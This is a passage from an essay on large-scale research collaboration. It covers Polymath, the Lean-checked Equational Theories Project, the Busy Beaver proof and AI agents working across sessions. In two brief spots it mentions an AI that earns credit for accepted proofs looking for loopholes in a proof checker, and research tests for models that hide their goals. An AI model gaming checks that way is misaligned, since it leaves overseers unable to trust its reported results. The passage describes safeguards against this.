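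The later rules describe the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress". It contains a real insight, such as why an approach fails, but is small enough for other people to absorb. Participants were meant to post when someone else could efficiently take over. Ought's relay players were also learning to judge when that was possible, but they had to stop when a timer ran out.

### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

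The first project, Polymath1, was about the density Hales-Jewett theorem. The theorem's setting is like a noughts and crosses board that is three cells wide but has many dimensions instead of two. Each cell is labelled with its coordinates, so the cells of the ordinary board run from 11 to 33. A line is made by replacing one or more digits of a label with x, then setting every x to 1, then 2, then 3. On the ordinary board, 1x gives the line 11, 12, 13, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, doesn't count as a line because it can't be made this way.

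A player can fill six of the nine cells on the ordinary board without completing a line. The theorem is that a player who fills any fixed share of the cells, even 1 percent, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. The same is true of boards four or more cells wide.

Mathematicians already had a proof, but it was difficult and used ergodic theory, a quite different branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted a proof that worked directly with the cells. He aimed only to prove the three-cell case by an approach he had in mind, or to explain why that approach wouldn't work.

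The discussion started on 1 February 2009, and on 10 March Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The participants had found a new proof of the whole theorem, using a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested. Writing it up took about six months, partly because the proof was scattered across hundreds of comments, according to Scientific American.

### Who wrote the comments, and who mattered

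The number of people behind the project depends on what counts as contributing. Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, gives 39 contributors and 1,228 comments. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people on the project's timeline of notable contributions. According to Scientific American, six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but said the number settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

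Aniket Kittur, one of CrowdForge's developers, analysed the comments with Justin Cranshaw in *The Polymath Project* (2011). They found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but that almost everybody wrote something highly influential. According to *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020), Cranshaw and Kittur counted a comment as important if it was a milestone on the timeline or helped to reach one, set off many other comments, or usefully linked other contributions. Gowers and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, emerged as leaders, possibly along with a third person. Some people made only a few comments, but very important ones. Senior mathematicians were neither more prolific nor more important than junior ones.

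These measures may favour the leaders. People may reply to Fields medallists because of their status, and Tao himself led the compiling of the timeline. Pease and colleagues also wanted more justification for Cranshaw and Kittur's measure of leadership. But any such bias would make it more striking that junior people and occasional visitors did so well.

Gowers and Tao wrote the most comments and did most of the coordinating. After every 100 comments, one of them summarised the thread and turned its loose ideas into mathematical statements. They also said which ideas seemed relevant and where the discussion should go next.

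The project split successfully into two main efforts. Tao led a group that calculated exact results for boards with few dimensions, while Gowers led the search for the general proof. Attempts to run parallel discussions within either effort mostly failed, except for a reading group that Tao set up for background material.

Tao told Aron that a project doesn't need a leading mathematician to moderate it, only someone willing to put time and energy into "organising the discussion and keeping it coherent". Cranshaw thought the leaders' fame had helped attract people. Both could be right, since fame may help a moderator attract participants without making them better at running the project.

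Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, studied five projects that led to published papers, with 57 to 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10 percent of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In the fifth, the most active 20 percent wrote that share. The most active contributors also replied to each other more often than expected by chance.

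Gargiulo and colleagues found that active members wrote more when more occasional contributors were present, and concluded that the occasional contributors made them more productive. An exciting week on a project could also explain both increases, by attracting occasional contributors and keeping active members busy.

They also looked for posts that changed the direction of the work. Their program scored a post highly if its mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts and resembled those in later ones. Some of the high-scoring posts came from occasional participants. The method tracks vocabulary, so it can show that an occasional participant changed the subject, but not that the change was good.

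### Why it was hard to join late

Gowers later explained why Polymath1 never became massive. He had hoped that many people could each make a small contribution, but hadn't fully considered that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture".

Jason Dyer, a mathematics teacher in Arizona, was a partial exception. He couldn't follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on a puzzle about removing coins from a triangular grid. Dyer and others suspected that the puzzle was related to the main problem. It wasn't related in the way they thought, but Aron reports that exploring it still led Dyer to contribute significantly to the proof. Dyer needed other people to work out where his results fitted.

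Following the conversation was a large part of the work. Nielsen points out in *On scaling up the Polymath project* that each new participant adds comments that all the others have to read. Once a project passes a certain size, people spend their time keeping up and do no mathematics. Nielsen guessed that Polymath1 was near this limit, and past it for some people who would have liked to join. At two minutes per comment, someone who arrived after all 1,228 comments were posted would need about 41 hours to catch up, and technical comments often take much longer to read.

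A chess game shows how a large group can avoid some of this. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played online against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. People who joined late could catch up quickly, and Nielsen's *update on the polymath project* gives two reasons. The first is that only the current position matters in chess, not how the players reached it. The second is that Irina Krush, one of the advisers to Kasparov's opponents, maintained a public analysis tree for much of the game, a branching record of possible moves and replies that summarised much of the best current thinking. The team relied on it when choosing moves.

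Foldit players also have the first advantage, because the screen shows the current protein. Mathematicians have no equivalent of the board, because the state of a proof attempt includes which ideas have failed and why. Polymath's closest equivalents to Krush's tree were the wiki and the regular summaries. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) quotes Gowers and Nielsen describing the blogs and wiki as a collective short-term working memory. But Barany thought participants used the wiki less than they might have, and Cranshaw complained that latecomers had to read through the posts in chronological order.

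A good record also takes continuous work. Other people could come and go during the chess game partly because Krush stayed.

Nielsen suggested borrowing two practices from open-source software, where anyone can read and improve the code. A new programmer can read the current code without reading the arguments that led to it, and can find small tasks with clear limits in a public list of bugs. Nielsen notes elsewhere that the most common contribution to such software changes a single line.

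Cranshaw proposed ranking comments by importance. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether software could recognise the comments that participants had marked as highlights. Their best programs did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics and clearly better than guessing, but the task was hard for both. An AI that summarises a long project by picking out the important parts may therefore miss some of them, although today's models are far more capable than the programs in that test. *CrowdMath* (2026), a more recent collection of research discussions from a student programme inspired by Polymath, labels each post by its role, such as asking a useful question, making progress, completing a proof or making a significant error.

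### From seventy million to 4,680

The clearest example of dividing up research came from Polymath8, which was about prime numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. Mathematicians write the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often as H₁, so Zhang had shown that H₁ ≤ 70,000,000, and the twin prime conjecture is that H₁ = 2.

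Zhang hadn't tried to make the number as small as possible. Within about two weeks, small changes to his argument had brought it below 60 million, and readers of a blog post by Scott Morrison were posting more improvements. They agreed to turn the discussion into a Polymath project. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) collects participants' recollections. Its byline, Polymath, is the name the projects use for their joint papers.

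Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers called admissible tuples. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its numbers miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible, and the primes 5, 7, 11 and 11, 13, 17 fit it. The pattern (0, 2, 4) isn't, because its numbers leave all three possible remainders on division by 3, so one of any three numbers spaced like this is divisible by 3.

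Zhang showed that if an admissible pattern has k = 3,500,000 numbers, then infinitely many shifted copies of it contain at least two primes. Those two primes are no further apart than the pattern is wide, and Zhang had a suitable pattern less than 70,000,000 wide. Mathematicians could therefore lower the bound by finding a narrower pattern with the same k, or by proving the result for a smaller k, which allows a much narrower pattern.

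| Stage of the work | k | Bound on H₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's paper | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Early numerical improvements | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Better choice of a function in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| After a paper by Janos Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of June 2013 | below 1,000 | below 7,000 |
| Final result of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The sieve in the table estimates how many primes a set contains by filtering out other numbers. Most of the improvement came in about a month.

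### The production line

By the second week of June, Tao and at least one other participant had read Zhang's whole paper, and Tao had written blog posts explaining its technical parts. The project then split into five loosely connected groups. Two estimated certain sums, which Zhang had divided into three types. The third combined these estimates into a single estimate of how evenly the primes are spread. The fourth used that estimate in the sieve to get a value of k, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern with k numbers.

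Tao compared this to a factory production line. When someone improved one of the first estimates, the third group updated its result, the fourth calculated a new k and the fifth a new bound. For several weeks, the numbers improved daily.

The groups could work separately because each needed only the others' results. Andrew Sutherland, who joined the search for narrow patterns, was not an expert in this kind of number theory, but he knew about the algorithms the search required. Wouter Castryck, in the same group, admitted he hadn't grasped every detail of the rest of the proof. Software gradually came to handle the exchange of results between groups. A public database stored the narrowest known pattern for each k up to 5,000, and a few lines of code could convert an improved estimate into a new k.

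The line still needed people who understood how it worked. When k fell to about 6,000, an error that had been too small to matter became a problem, because it grew as k shrank. Pintz found a better way to set up the sieve, which reduced the error to almost nothing and brought k down to about 5,000. In a strict workflow like the ones Retelny and colleagues studied, the people at that step might have kept following the old method.

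The division also came from Zhang's proof, which already had separate parts with clear connections between them. Polymath1 had no finished proof of the kind it wanted, and its attempts to split the work further mostly failed. So Polymath8 is good evidence that people can divide the work of improving an existing proof, but much weaker evidence that they could have divided the search for Zhang's proof.

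Because the project had a single number to lower, everyone could see its progress. Tao called the number a proxy for the technical advances, and colleagues at other universities would ask him for the latest value. Maynard and Sutherland thought that a clear measure of progress had kept people going. The number resembled Foldit's score, but no program could confirm it, so people had to check the proof behind each new bound.

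This became harder when they wrote the paper, which ran to 163 pages, three times the length of Zhang's. Tao remarked that nobody had needed to absorb the whole argument at once during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, read the whole paper line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a similar paper without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's" could have serious errors if its authors worked separately and didn't fully master every part. The Equational Theories Project later used a computer for this kind of line-by-line checking.

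### Ten minutes of effort

Tao was working on another project that he expected to take months or years, and planned to spend only a few minutes on prime gaps. But he kept coming back, because "with just ten minutes of effort" he had a chance to lower the bound and briefly hold the world record.

Polymath8 took more sustained work than this picture of short episodes suggests. Running the first phase took several months of Tao's time, and he shelved the other project. Sutherland spent most of his summer on the search for narrow patterns. Other participants were also surprised by how much time they gave. One was James Maynard, who joined later and found that the work suited short bursts between journeys.

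A participant might write a comment in ten minutes but think about the problem for the rest of the day. Philippe Michel once tested an idea by email during a thesis defence. Another participant, Pace Nielsen, realised on waking one morning that the group's attempted construction would contradict a known limit on sieves. The point fits in one sentence, but only someone who had been following the construction and knew about the limit could have made it.

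Polymath therefore restricted its participants much less than its short comments suggest. The active participants came back daily for weeks, remembered the earlier discussion and could read all of it. The few experts who arrived later are only a weak exception, because they brought work of their own. Michel, Kowalski and two colleagues had been improving related estimates for months, and Thomas Engelsma contributed a database of patterns that he had begun more than a decade earlier.

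The format did help make use of small improvements. Michel thought that without Polymath his group would probably never have published its improvement and would have forgotten about it. Kowalski agreed with another mathematician that the project had brought together many small improvements that would otherwise have appeared much more slowly, if at all.

### Maynard's shortcut

In October 2013, while the participants were proofreading their paper, Maynard announced that he had lowered the bound to 600. He had been a graduate student working on closely related problems when Zhang's result appeared. He had not taken part in Polymath8, and although he read several of its posts, he tried to avoid competing with it. While revisiting some ideas about the sieve from several months earlier, he saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him the first time.

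Maynard's method did not need the new estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. These were the hardest part of Zhang's proof, and three of the five Polymath groups had worked on them. Maynard's method also gave the first bounds for groups of three or more primes, which Zhang's method could not provide.

Nobody could have found this by improving one step of the argument. Each group was trying to produce a better number for the next group to use, and their improvements showed up in the figure that everyone watched. Someone had to think about the whole argument, as Maynard had done on his own for months, to see that half of the steps were unnecessary.

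The important idea does not seem to have required solitary thought. Tao was running the project and reading its comments every day, and he had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, though without Maynard's precise numbers. Both men had long been familiar with the problem, which suggests that memory and a view of the whole matter more than being alone or working in long unbroken sessions.

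By his own account, Maynard dropped the idea and picked it up again months later, so the discovery didn't require uninterrupted work. An AI might do the same with notes from an earlier episode. But notes from Maynard's first attempt would have recorded a method that didn't work, and he had to see what was missing. Nobody knows whether a capable stranger with the same notes would have seen it. This is also only one discovery, and most of the many mathematicians thinking about prime gaps that year didn't make it.

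Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound from 600 to 246 in about eight months. The production line's estimates were difficult to combine with his method for this purpose, so the participants made his computer code faster and ran it on more powerful machines. This got them to 300, and further improvements to the method got them to 246.

The second phase also produced a new idea. Maynard's method gives a bound of 12 if mathematicians assume an unproved conjecture about how primes are spread. To do better, the group had to raise a measure of the sieve's efficiency above 2. They raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. After several weeks, they found a trick that let them use a slightly wider range of functions but somewhat reduced the quantity they were maximising. The gain outweighed the loss, and the measure rose to 2.018. This brought the bound down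 to 8, under a stronger assumption, and later work reached 6, the lowest that sieve methods alone can give. So a group in continuous discussion could do more than adjust numbers, although by then it included both people who had discovered the new method.

### The projects that stalled

The Polymath wiki lists sixteen numbered projects, and Gargiulo and colleagues count six that led to a peer-reviewed paper. One of the successes, a problem about measuring lengths in groups, took five days in December 2017. Several of the unsuccessful projects started with as much activity as the successful ones and then stopped.

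The participants in Polymath8 describe a common pattern in which the first promising ideas run into obstacles that nobody can get past, and then too few people keep paying attention. Polymath4, for example, looked for a fast way to find a large prime without relying on chance. Known methods take roughly √N steps to find a prime larger than N, so finding a hundred-digit prime would take about 10⁵⁰ steps. In August 2009, less than a week after the formal launch, Tao (2009) wrote in *(Research Thread III) Deterministic way to find primes* that the project was having particular difficulty getting past this barrier. The project ended with a publishable partial result but no faster method.

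Pease and colleagues say that these projects failed to find a mathematical breakthrough, but that the format was not at fault. It is hard to tell whether the format contributed to the failure. A format can make breakthroughs less likely, and Kloumann and colleagues suggest that rules favouring quick, small posts may have been less natural than long private reflection. But most attempts on famous open problems fail however people organise them.

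Kloumann and colleagues also compared the research projects with four "mini-polymaths", which applied the same format to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants solved every problem, usually within a day or two. The problems were hard, but everyone knew each had a fairly short solution. Discussion was less dominated by a few people than in the research projects. This fits the idea that solving open problems depends more on people who know the whole project, though the smaller scale of the mini-polymaths could also explain it.

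Some of the stalled work was useful later. Polymath7 studied how heat spreads in a triangle, and a mathematician used ideas from it in a separate paper. Polymath5 tried to solve the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s must become badly unbalanced if one looks only at evenly spaced terms. The project had stopped by the end of 2012, but its partial results stayed in the public record and helped Tao, who had taken part in it, solve the problem in 2015.

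Few mathematicians adopted the format. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur called Polymath1 "a bit of a perfect storm", at a time when people were trying new ways to collaborate online. Sutherland listed four advantages that Polymath8 had, without claiming that every project needs them all: a famous problem, a measurable goal, more or less independent parts, and a leader who could see how the whole project fit together. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* describes a planned successor, with Dyer on its team, in which AI would manage discussions, contribute ideas and verify proofs.

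## The Equational Theories Project: contributions checked by computer

The Equational Theories Project was an online collaboration in algebra that Terence Tao launched in September 2024. It resembled a Polymath project, except that people wrote their proofs in a language called Lean and a computer checked them. Polymath8 had relied on one expert to check its whole paper, but this project had 22 million questions to answer, too many for anyone to check the proofs by reading them.

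Tao had predicted something like this ten years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that he suggested on a 2014 panel that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of human referees checking the results. The audience found this hard to believe.

### Does one law imply another?

The commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any rule that combines two things into one. The associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Addition obeys both laws, but an operation can obey one without the other. *Case Study* (2026) gives the example of averaging two numbers, which is commutative. Averaging 0 and 0 gives 0, and averaging that with 4 gives 2. But averaging 0 and 4 first gives 2, and averaging 0 with that gives 1. So averaging isn't associative, and this single counterexample proves that the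 commutative law doesn't imply the associative law.

Other implications do hold. For example, law 4 on the project's list, x = x ◇ y, implies law 10, x = x ◇ (y ◇ x). Law 4 is true for every y, so one can replace y with y ◇ x, which gives law 10.

The project took all 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, leaving out duplicates, and asked whether each law implied each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Many of these questions take perhaps an hour with pen and paper, according to slides that Bolan and colleagues prepared for a talk in September 2025. At an hour each, one person working day and night would need about 2,500 years to answer them all. Mathematicians have also proved that no single method can answer every question of this kind, and some counterexamples need infinitely many elements.

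Tao first suggested the problem on social media in 2023, as something for a graduate student, but nobody volunteered. A year later he wanted a pilot project for large-scale collaboration and had a list of desired features. The problem should split into loosely connected pieces that need little advanced mathematics, and solving one piece should help with others. Contributions should be easy to check, and there should be a numerical measure of how much remained to be done. The old problem fitted this list very well. The project's success is therefore good evidence about problems with these features, but much weaker evidence about research in general.

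### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the assumptions, accepted axioms or results it has already checked. The proof that law 4 implies law 10 needs little more than `h x (y ◇ x)`, which applies the assumption h with y ◇ x in place of its second variable. If a contributor typed `h x (x ◇ y)` by mistake, Lean would reject the proof because the result would be a different law.

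In a small collaboration, people read each other's arguments and learn how far to trust them. This project had more than fifty contributors with different backgrounds, spread over many time zones, so they couldn't do this. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that many of the informal proofs contained serious errors. Petracci, a participant who wrote a thesis about the project, describes one such proof, that law 1516 doesn't imply law 255, whose errors were found only when it was put into Lean.

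Once Lean has accepted a result, anyone can build on it without reading the proof or knowing who wrote it. The relay programmers had no guarantee that the code they inherited was correct, and none of them found the bug in it.

### One contribution from start to finish

Law 1286 is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y), and law 3 is x = x ◇ x. To show that the first doesn't imply the second, a contributor needs an operation that obeys law 1286 but not law 3. One that works uses the numbers from 0 to 10. To find x ◇ y, calculate x + 7y and keep the remainder on division by 11. Then 1 ◇ 1 is 8, so law 3 fails. To check law 1286, start with the innermost brackets and drop multiples of 11:

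- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y = x

A contributor who finds this operation while the question is still open can mention it on Zulip, the chat forum where the project held its discussions. They can also enter its full table of results into Finite Magma Explorer, a web tool that tests the operation against all 4,694 laws and reports whether it settles any open question.

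An organiser then creates a task on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The contributor claims the task by commenting on it, and software prevents anyone else from claiming it at the same time. The contributor then writes the proof in Lean and submits it as a proposed change to the shared code, or gives the task up if they get stuck.

When a contributor submits a proof, software automatically compiles the whole project with the new proof in it, and two other programs recheck the proofs in case the main check missed an error. An organiser also reviews the submission. If it passes, the proof becomes part of the project, the task moves to the "completed" column, and the public count of open questions goes down.

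A contributor needs to know only what two of the laws mean and how to write a proof in Lean, whereas a participant in Polymath1 had to follow the whole project.

### Tao's task lists

Tao had organised an earlier Lean project by hand, in which volunteers translated an existing proof of the Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture into Lean. The conjecture is about sets that hardly grow when one adds their members together.

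They worked from a blueprint, a document that breaks a proof into many small intermediate results and shows which depend on which. Tao was struck by how well this separated the work. A contributor could prove one intermediate result without understanding the whole argument, while people who understood the argument could improve the blueprint without knowing much about Lean.

Tao posted lists of outstanding tasks on Zulip, and people replied to claim them. He wrote each name beside its task, first come, first served, and updated the list when somebody gave up. This worked, but Bolan and colleagues describe it as time-consuming. In the Equational Theories Project, software recorded the claims instead, which left the organisers more time to review proofs and help people. A project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean has since adopted the same system.

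For the Freiman-Ruzsa proof, somebody who understood the argument had to divide it up. The Equational Theories Project started with a list of separate questions, so its work was already divided. Its contributors had no proof to follow, though, and wrote blueprints for the difficult cases as they worked them out.

### What the organisers still did

Software took over much of the routine coordination, but nearly every part of the work still needed people.

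| Part of the work | Software | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out tasks | Recorded claims and allowed one person per task | Turned discussions into tasks and followed up on them |
| Checking | Checked every proof | Reviewed the code and made sure that statements meant what people intended |
| Keeping the record | Updated the list of open questions after each change | Kept a log of the project's progress |
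| Joining the results | Worked out what else followed from each proof | Agreed on shared definitions |
| Solving problems | Reported errors | Repaired the software and helped contributors who were stuck |

Bolan and colleagues compare the organisers, who need a reasonable grasp of both the big picture and the mathematical details, to the lead scientists of a large experiment. They also wish they had set up a proper team before the project began. With few reviewers at the start, the project ended up with some poor design choices that were hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of one basic structure in Lean before realising that Lean's standard library already had it.

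Contributors also started investigations that the organisers hadn't planned, without asking permission, and one who joined later introduced a technique that the first participants hadn't known. The automatic checks applied only to the finished proof, so people could find it however they liked. The workflows that Retelny and colleagues studied left much less room for unplanned work.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

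Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose somebody enters the commutative law as x ◇ y = x ◇ y. Both sides are identical, so every operation obeys it, and Lean would accept proofs that every other law implies it. Each proof would be correct, but the project's results for the commutative law would be about a different law. A person who knows what the statement should be has to read it to catch the error.

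The project also used a lot of software that Lean didn't check, such as the programs that drew charts and collected results. Bolan and colleagues point out that a small indexing error in one of these programs could produce many false conjectures and mislead contributors.

Contributors can cheat a proof checker too. The organisers therefore banned one Lean command that relies on parts of the software outside the kernel, and used a separate program to make sure no proof had added axioms. They had AI tools partly in mind, since an AI that gets credit for every accepted proof may look for loopholes as well as proofs. So people still have to decide what to prove and which shortcuts to forbid.

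### Millions of easy questions and a few hard ones

The project answered its last question on 14 April 2025, about seven months after it began. About 37 percent of the implications are true. Contributors proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications directly in Lean, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. For example, if law A implies law B, and B implies law C, then A implies C. If A implies B but doesn't imply C, then B can't imply C.

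Most of the questions were easy for a computer. An operation on four elements is a table with four rows and four columns, and there are about 4.3 billion ways to fill it in. Contributors had a computer try every table with up to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables were enough to settle 13.6 million questions, or about 98 percent of those where the answer was no. Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, were similarly fast at finding the implications that hold.

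Trying every table stopped being practical at five elements, because there are about 70 million times as many tables as with four. People then had to find cleverer constructions. They first looked at tables defined by a simple formula, such as x + 7y, and later built infinite examples step by step.

About two dozen of the questions each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest task was to show that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817. Several people contributed to the proof, which took several months to find and put into Lean, and they rewrote its blueprint several times. The Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long.

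So the figure of 22 million makes the project look more divisible than it was. A few hundred tables settled most of the questions, but several people worked for months on a single one. The easy questions still helped with the hard ones, because a method that failed on a hard question often worked on easier ones. Contributors could test a new idea, get some results and add it to the methods that the last questions required. The proof for law 1729 combined many of these methods. Polymath projects that got stuck on one famous problem had fewer ways to use a partly successful idea.

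The order of the work also affected what the project produced. Some contributors developed a sophisticated theory of law 854 to settle questions about it, and others then found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues note that nobody would have developed the theory if the counterexamples had come first. They also suspect that the project missed some more interesting proofs because it used theorem provers early.

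### The question that remains open

The project also studied which implications hold for operations on finite sets. It settled all of them except one and its mirror image, in which the operands of every ◇ are swapped. The open question is whether law 677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies law 255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x, for finite sets. There is an infinite counterexample, but nobody has found a finite one or proved that none exists.

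Tao opened a chat thread about this question on 5 December 2024 (Tao 2024, *FINITE*). Two days later Jose Brox posted a computer-generated proof that the implication holds under an extra condition. Tao asked for a version that people could understand. Within an hour Matthew Bolan had picked out the key step, and six minutes after that Tao showed that law 255 follows from a much weaker condition, namely that every x has some y for which y ◇ x = x. Any counterexample must therefore contain an x with no such y.

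Each of these messages was short and built directly on the one before, which is how Gowers had hoped Polymath comments would work. But the people who wrote them already knew the problem well, as did many who continued the discussion. Brox and another early participant, Bruno Le Floch, were still posting in the thread in February 2026.

At a workshop in late January 2026, David Renshaw and George Tsoukalas, with some help from AI, built several finite operations that obey law 677. One of them, with 55 elements, was the same as one that Le Floch had already found and mentioned in the thread but hadn't added to the shared database. Lean can check that a result is correct, but it couldn't have prevented this duplication.

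*Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws*, a follow-up study from March 2026, still lists the question as undetermined, and nobody seems to have settled it since.

### From AI assistance to AI agents

Tao and others had hoped that large language models would write many of the proofs, but the models available at the time were of limited use, and older kinds of theorem prover did much more. The language models helped write code for the web tools and complete lines of Lean. Once, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules that settled every question about what one particular law implies, which people could then verify. On most of the hard questions, the models suggested nothing useful that the participants hadn't already thought of.

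Participants also trained a small neural network to predict the answers without proving anything. It was right 99.7 percent of the time, which leaves about 66,000 wrong answers among 22 million, and the predictions alone don't show which ones are wrong. Such a network could help people decide what to try to prove first.

By 2026, AI agents could do much more of the work. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes SEMIBASE, a project on semigroups, which are sets with an associative operation. The aim is to determine, for each small semigroup, whether all its laws follow from a finite list of them. AI agents looked for suitable lists, wrote the proofs and wrote the programs that settled most cases. Another agent rebuilt the proofs from their source code, and Lean checked everything at the end.

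SEMIBASE has covered all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. Because Lean checked the proofs, people could leave almost all the mathematics to the agents. They still had to choose which semigroups to work on, approve changes, and notice when agents stalled and restart them. This took about 1,100 prompts over three months, or roughly 12 a day. There are 836,021 semigroups with seven elements, so the next stage will be a harder test.

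Other researchers have continued the original project's work. The project had identified 96 slightly longer laws that allow no finite example with more than one element and had no known infinite example. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) settles 28 of these with proofs in Lean. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses the project's software that turns a theorem prover's output into Lean proofs.

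### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The Busy Beaver Challenge, another large collaboration, also ended with a computer-checked proof, although nobody had planned one. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a small table of rules. Some of these machines stop and others run forever. The project set out to find the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping. The record had been 47,176,870 since 1989, but nobody had proved that it was the maximum.

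Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* how Tristan Stérin started a website for the problem in 2022. Most contributors had no academic post. They wrote programs that could each prove that a large family of machines runs forever. At first, people checked these programs. Someone else had to rewrite each one independently and get the same results, and the method needed a written proof that it was correct.

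In spring 2024 a contributor, mxdys, surprised the others by releasing a complete proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean. It covered 181,385,789 machines and confirmed that the record was the maximum. The proof combined two years of the group's work with many new ideas. One person had therefore done much of the integration without anyone assigning the job. As in the Equational Theories Project, a few cases were much harder than the rest. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

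Even with computer checking, the group still had problems with its shared record. About 400 people had exchanged around 135,000 chat messages, and many newcomers felt overwhelmed. Some participants had to act as "research maintainers" and keep track of what the group knew. People also had to check what the final theorem meant. *Coq-BB5* (mxdys, 2024) names two reviewers who confirmed that the formal statement matched the intended result. The statement and its definitions take up only 121 lines, so checking them was far easier than reading the whole proof.

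### Research without a checker

Lean can check a claim only when people can state it precisely and prove it. This covers much of mathematics and some questions about software, such as whether a program can ever let a bank balance go negative. It doesn't cover most experimental science. No proof could have shown whether Foldit's proteins would fold, because that depended on how real molecules behave.

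Much alignment research has the same limitation. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a new test can detect that a model is hiding its goals. A computer can check that the test runs and that the statistics are correct. But nobody has a formal definition of hiding one's goals that a proof could use, so people have to judge whether the test measures the right thing. They could replace that judgement with a score, but a score can reward the wrong results, as Foldit's did. Arguments about dangers that nobody can yet test are even harder to check, and Carlsmith worries most about this kind of work.

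Even the Equational Theories Project had aims that Lean couldn't check. Its participants hoped to turn their results into a benchmark for comparing theorem provers, but they lacked the expertise to build one that met specialists' standards. They also hoped to discover unusually interesting laws, and they found one, law 1485, that seems to allow finite examples only when the number of elements is a square or twice a square. Lean could check a proof of this if anyone found one, but a person had to notice the pattern and decide it was worth explaining.

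## AI research systems built from short sessions

In a chain, a developer splits a task into a sequence of calls to a language model and passes the output of each call to the next. A call has no memory beyond the text it receives, so a chain is much like a crowd workflow with a model in place of each worker.

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared crowdsourcing workflows with LLM chains in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*. They collected 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on chains, and catalogued how each system split, checked and combined its work. They left out systems in which workers only voted in parallel, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers did.

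They then rebuilt three crowd workflows with a language model doing the workers' tasks. Cascade sorts items into categories, Soylent shortens text and Mechanical Novel writes short stories. To shorten a text, a chain can find the wordy sentences, edit each one separately and combine the edits into versions of different lengths. The user then picks a version with a slider.

The basic method worked with models too. Raters preferred the chain's stories to those the model wrote from a single prompt, and users could control a story's elements more precisely. Variety was harder to get. A CrowdForge user could ask twenty people for an outline and expect twenty different ideas, but repeated calls to one model don't differ the way people do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that designers had to build variety in explicitly and allow for the model's limited ability to check its own output. But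 models are faster and cheaper than crowd workers, so a chain can include more steps.

The models were from 2023, and none of the three tasks was research. A chain is also usually a fixed workflow, so it has the problems that Retelny and colleagues found in such workflows when something unexpected happens.

### Notes for the next session

By 2025, models could write code, run it and decide what to do next, so developers no longer had to specify every step in advance. They still had to deal with the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, because a long project produces more text than that.

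AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, summarises a method that Anthropic described in November 2025. If a user asks for a copy of the chat program Slack, the first session turns the request into a list of features and creates a progress file, a code repository and a setup script. Each later session builds one feature and leaves notes for the next. The files record which features pass their tests.

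Ought's relay players had come to similar habits only after several attempts, whereas here the developers made the handover part of the instructions.

### A C compiler from 2,000 sessions

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger relay. In early 2026, 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. A compiler translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. Even if all 16 agents worked day and night, the sessions can't have averaged much more than 2.7 hours.

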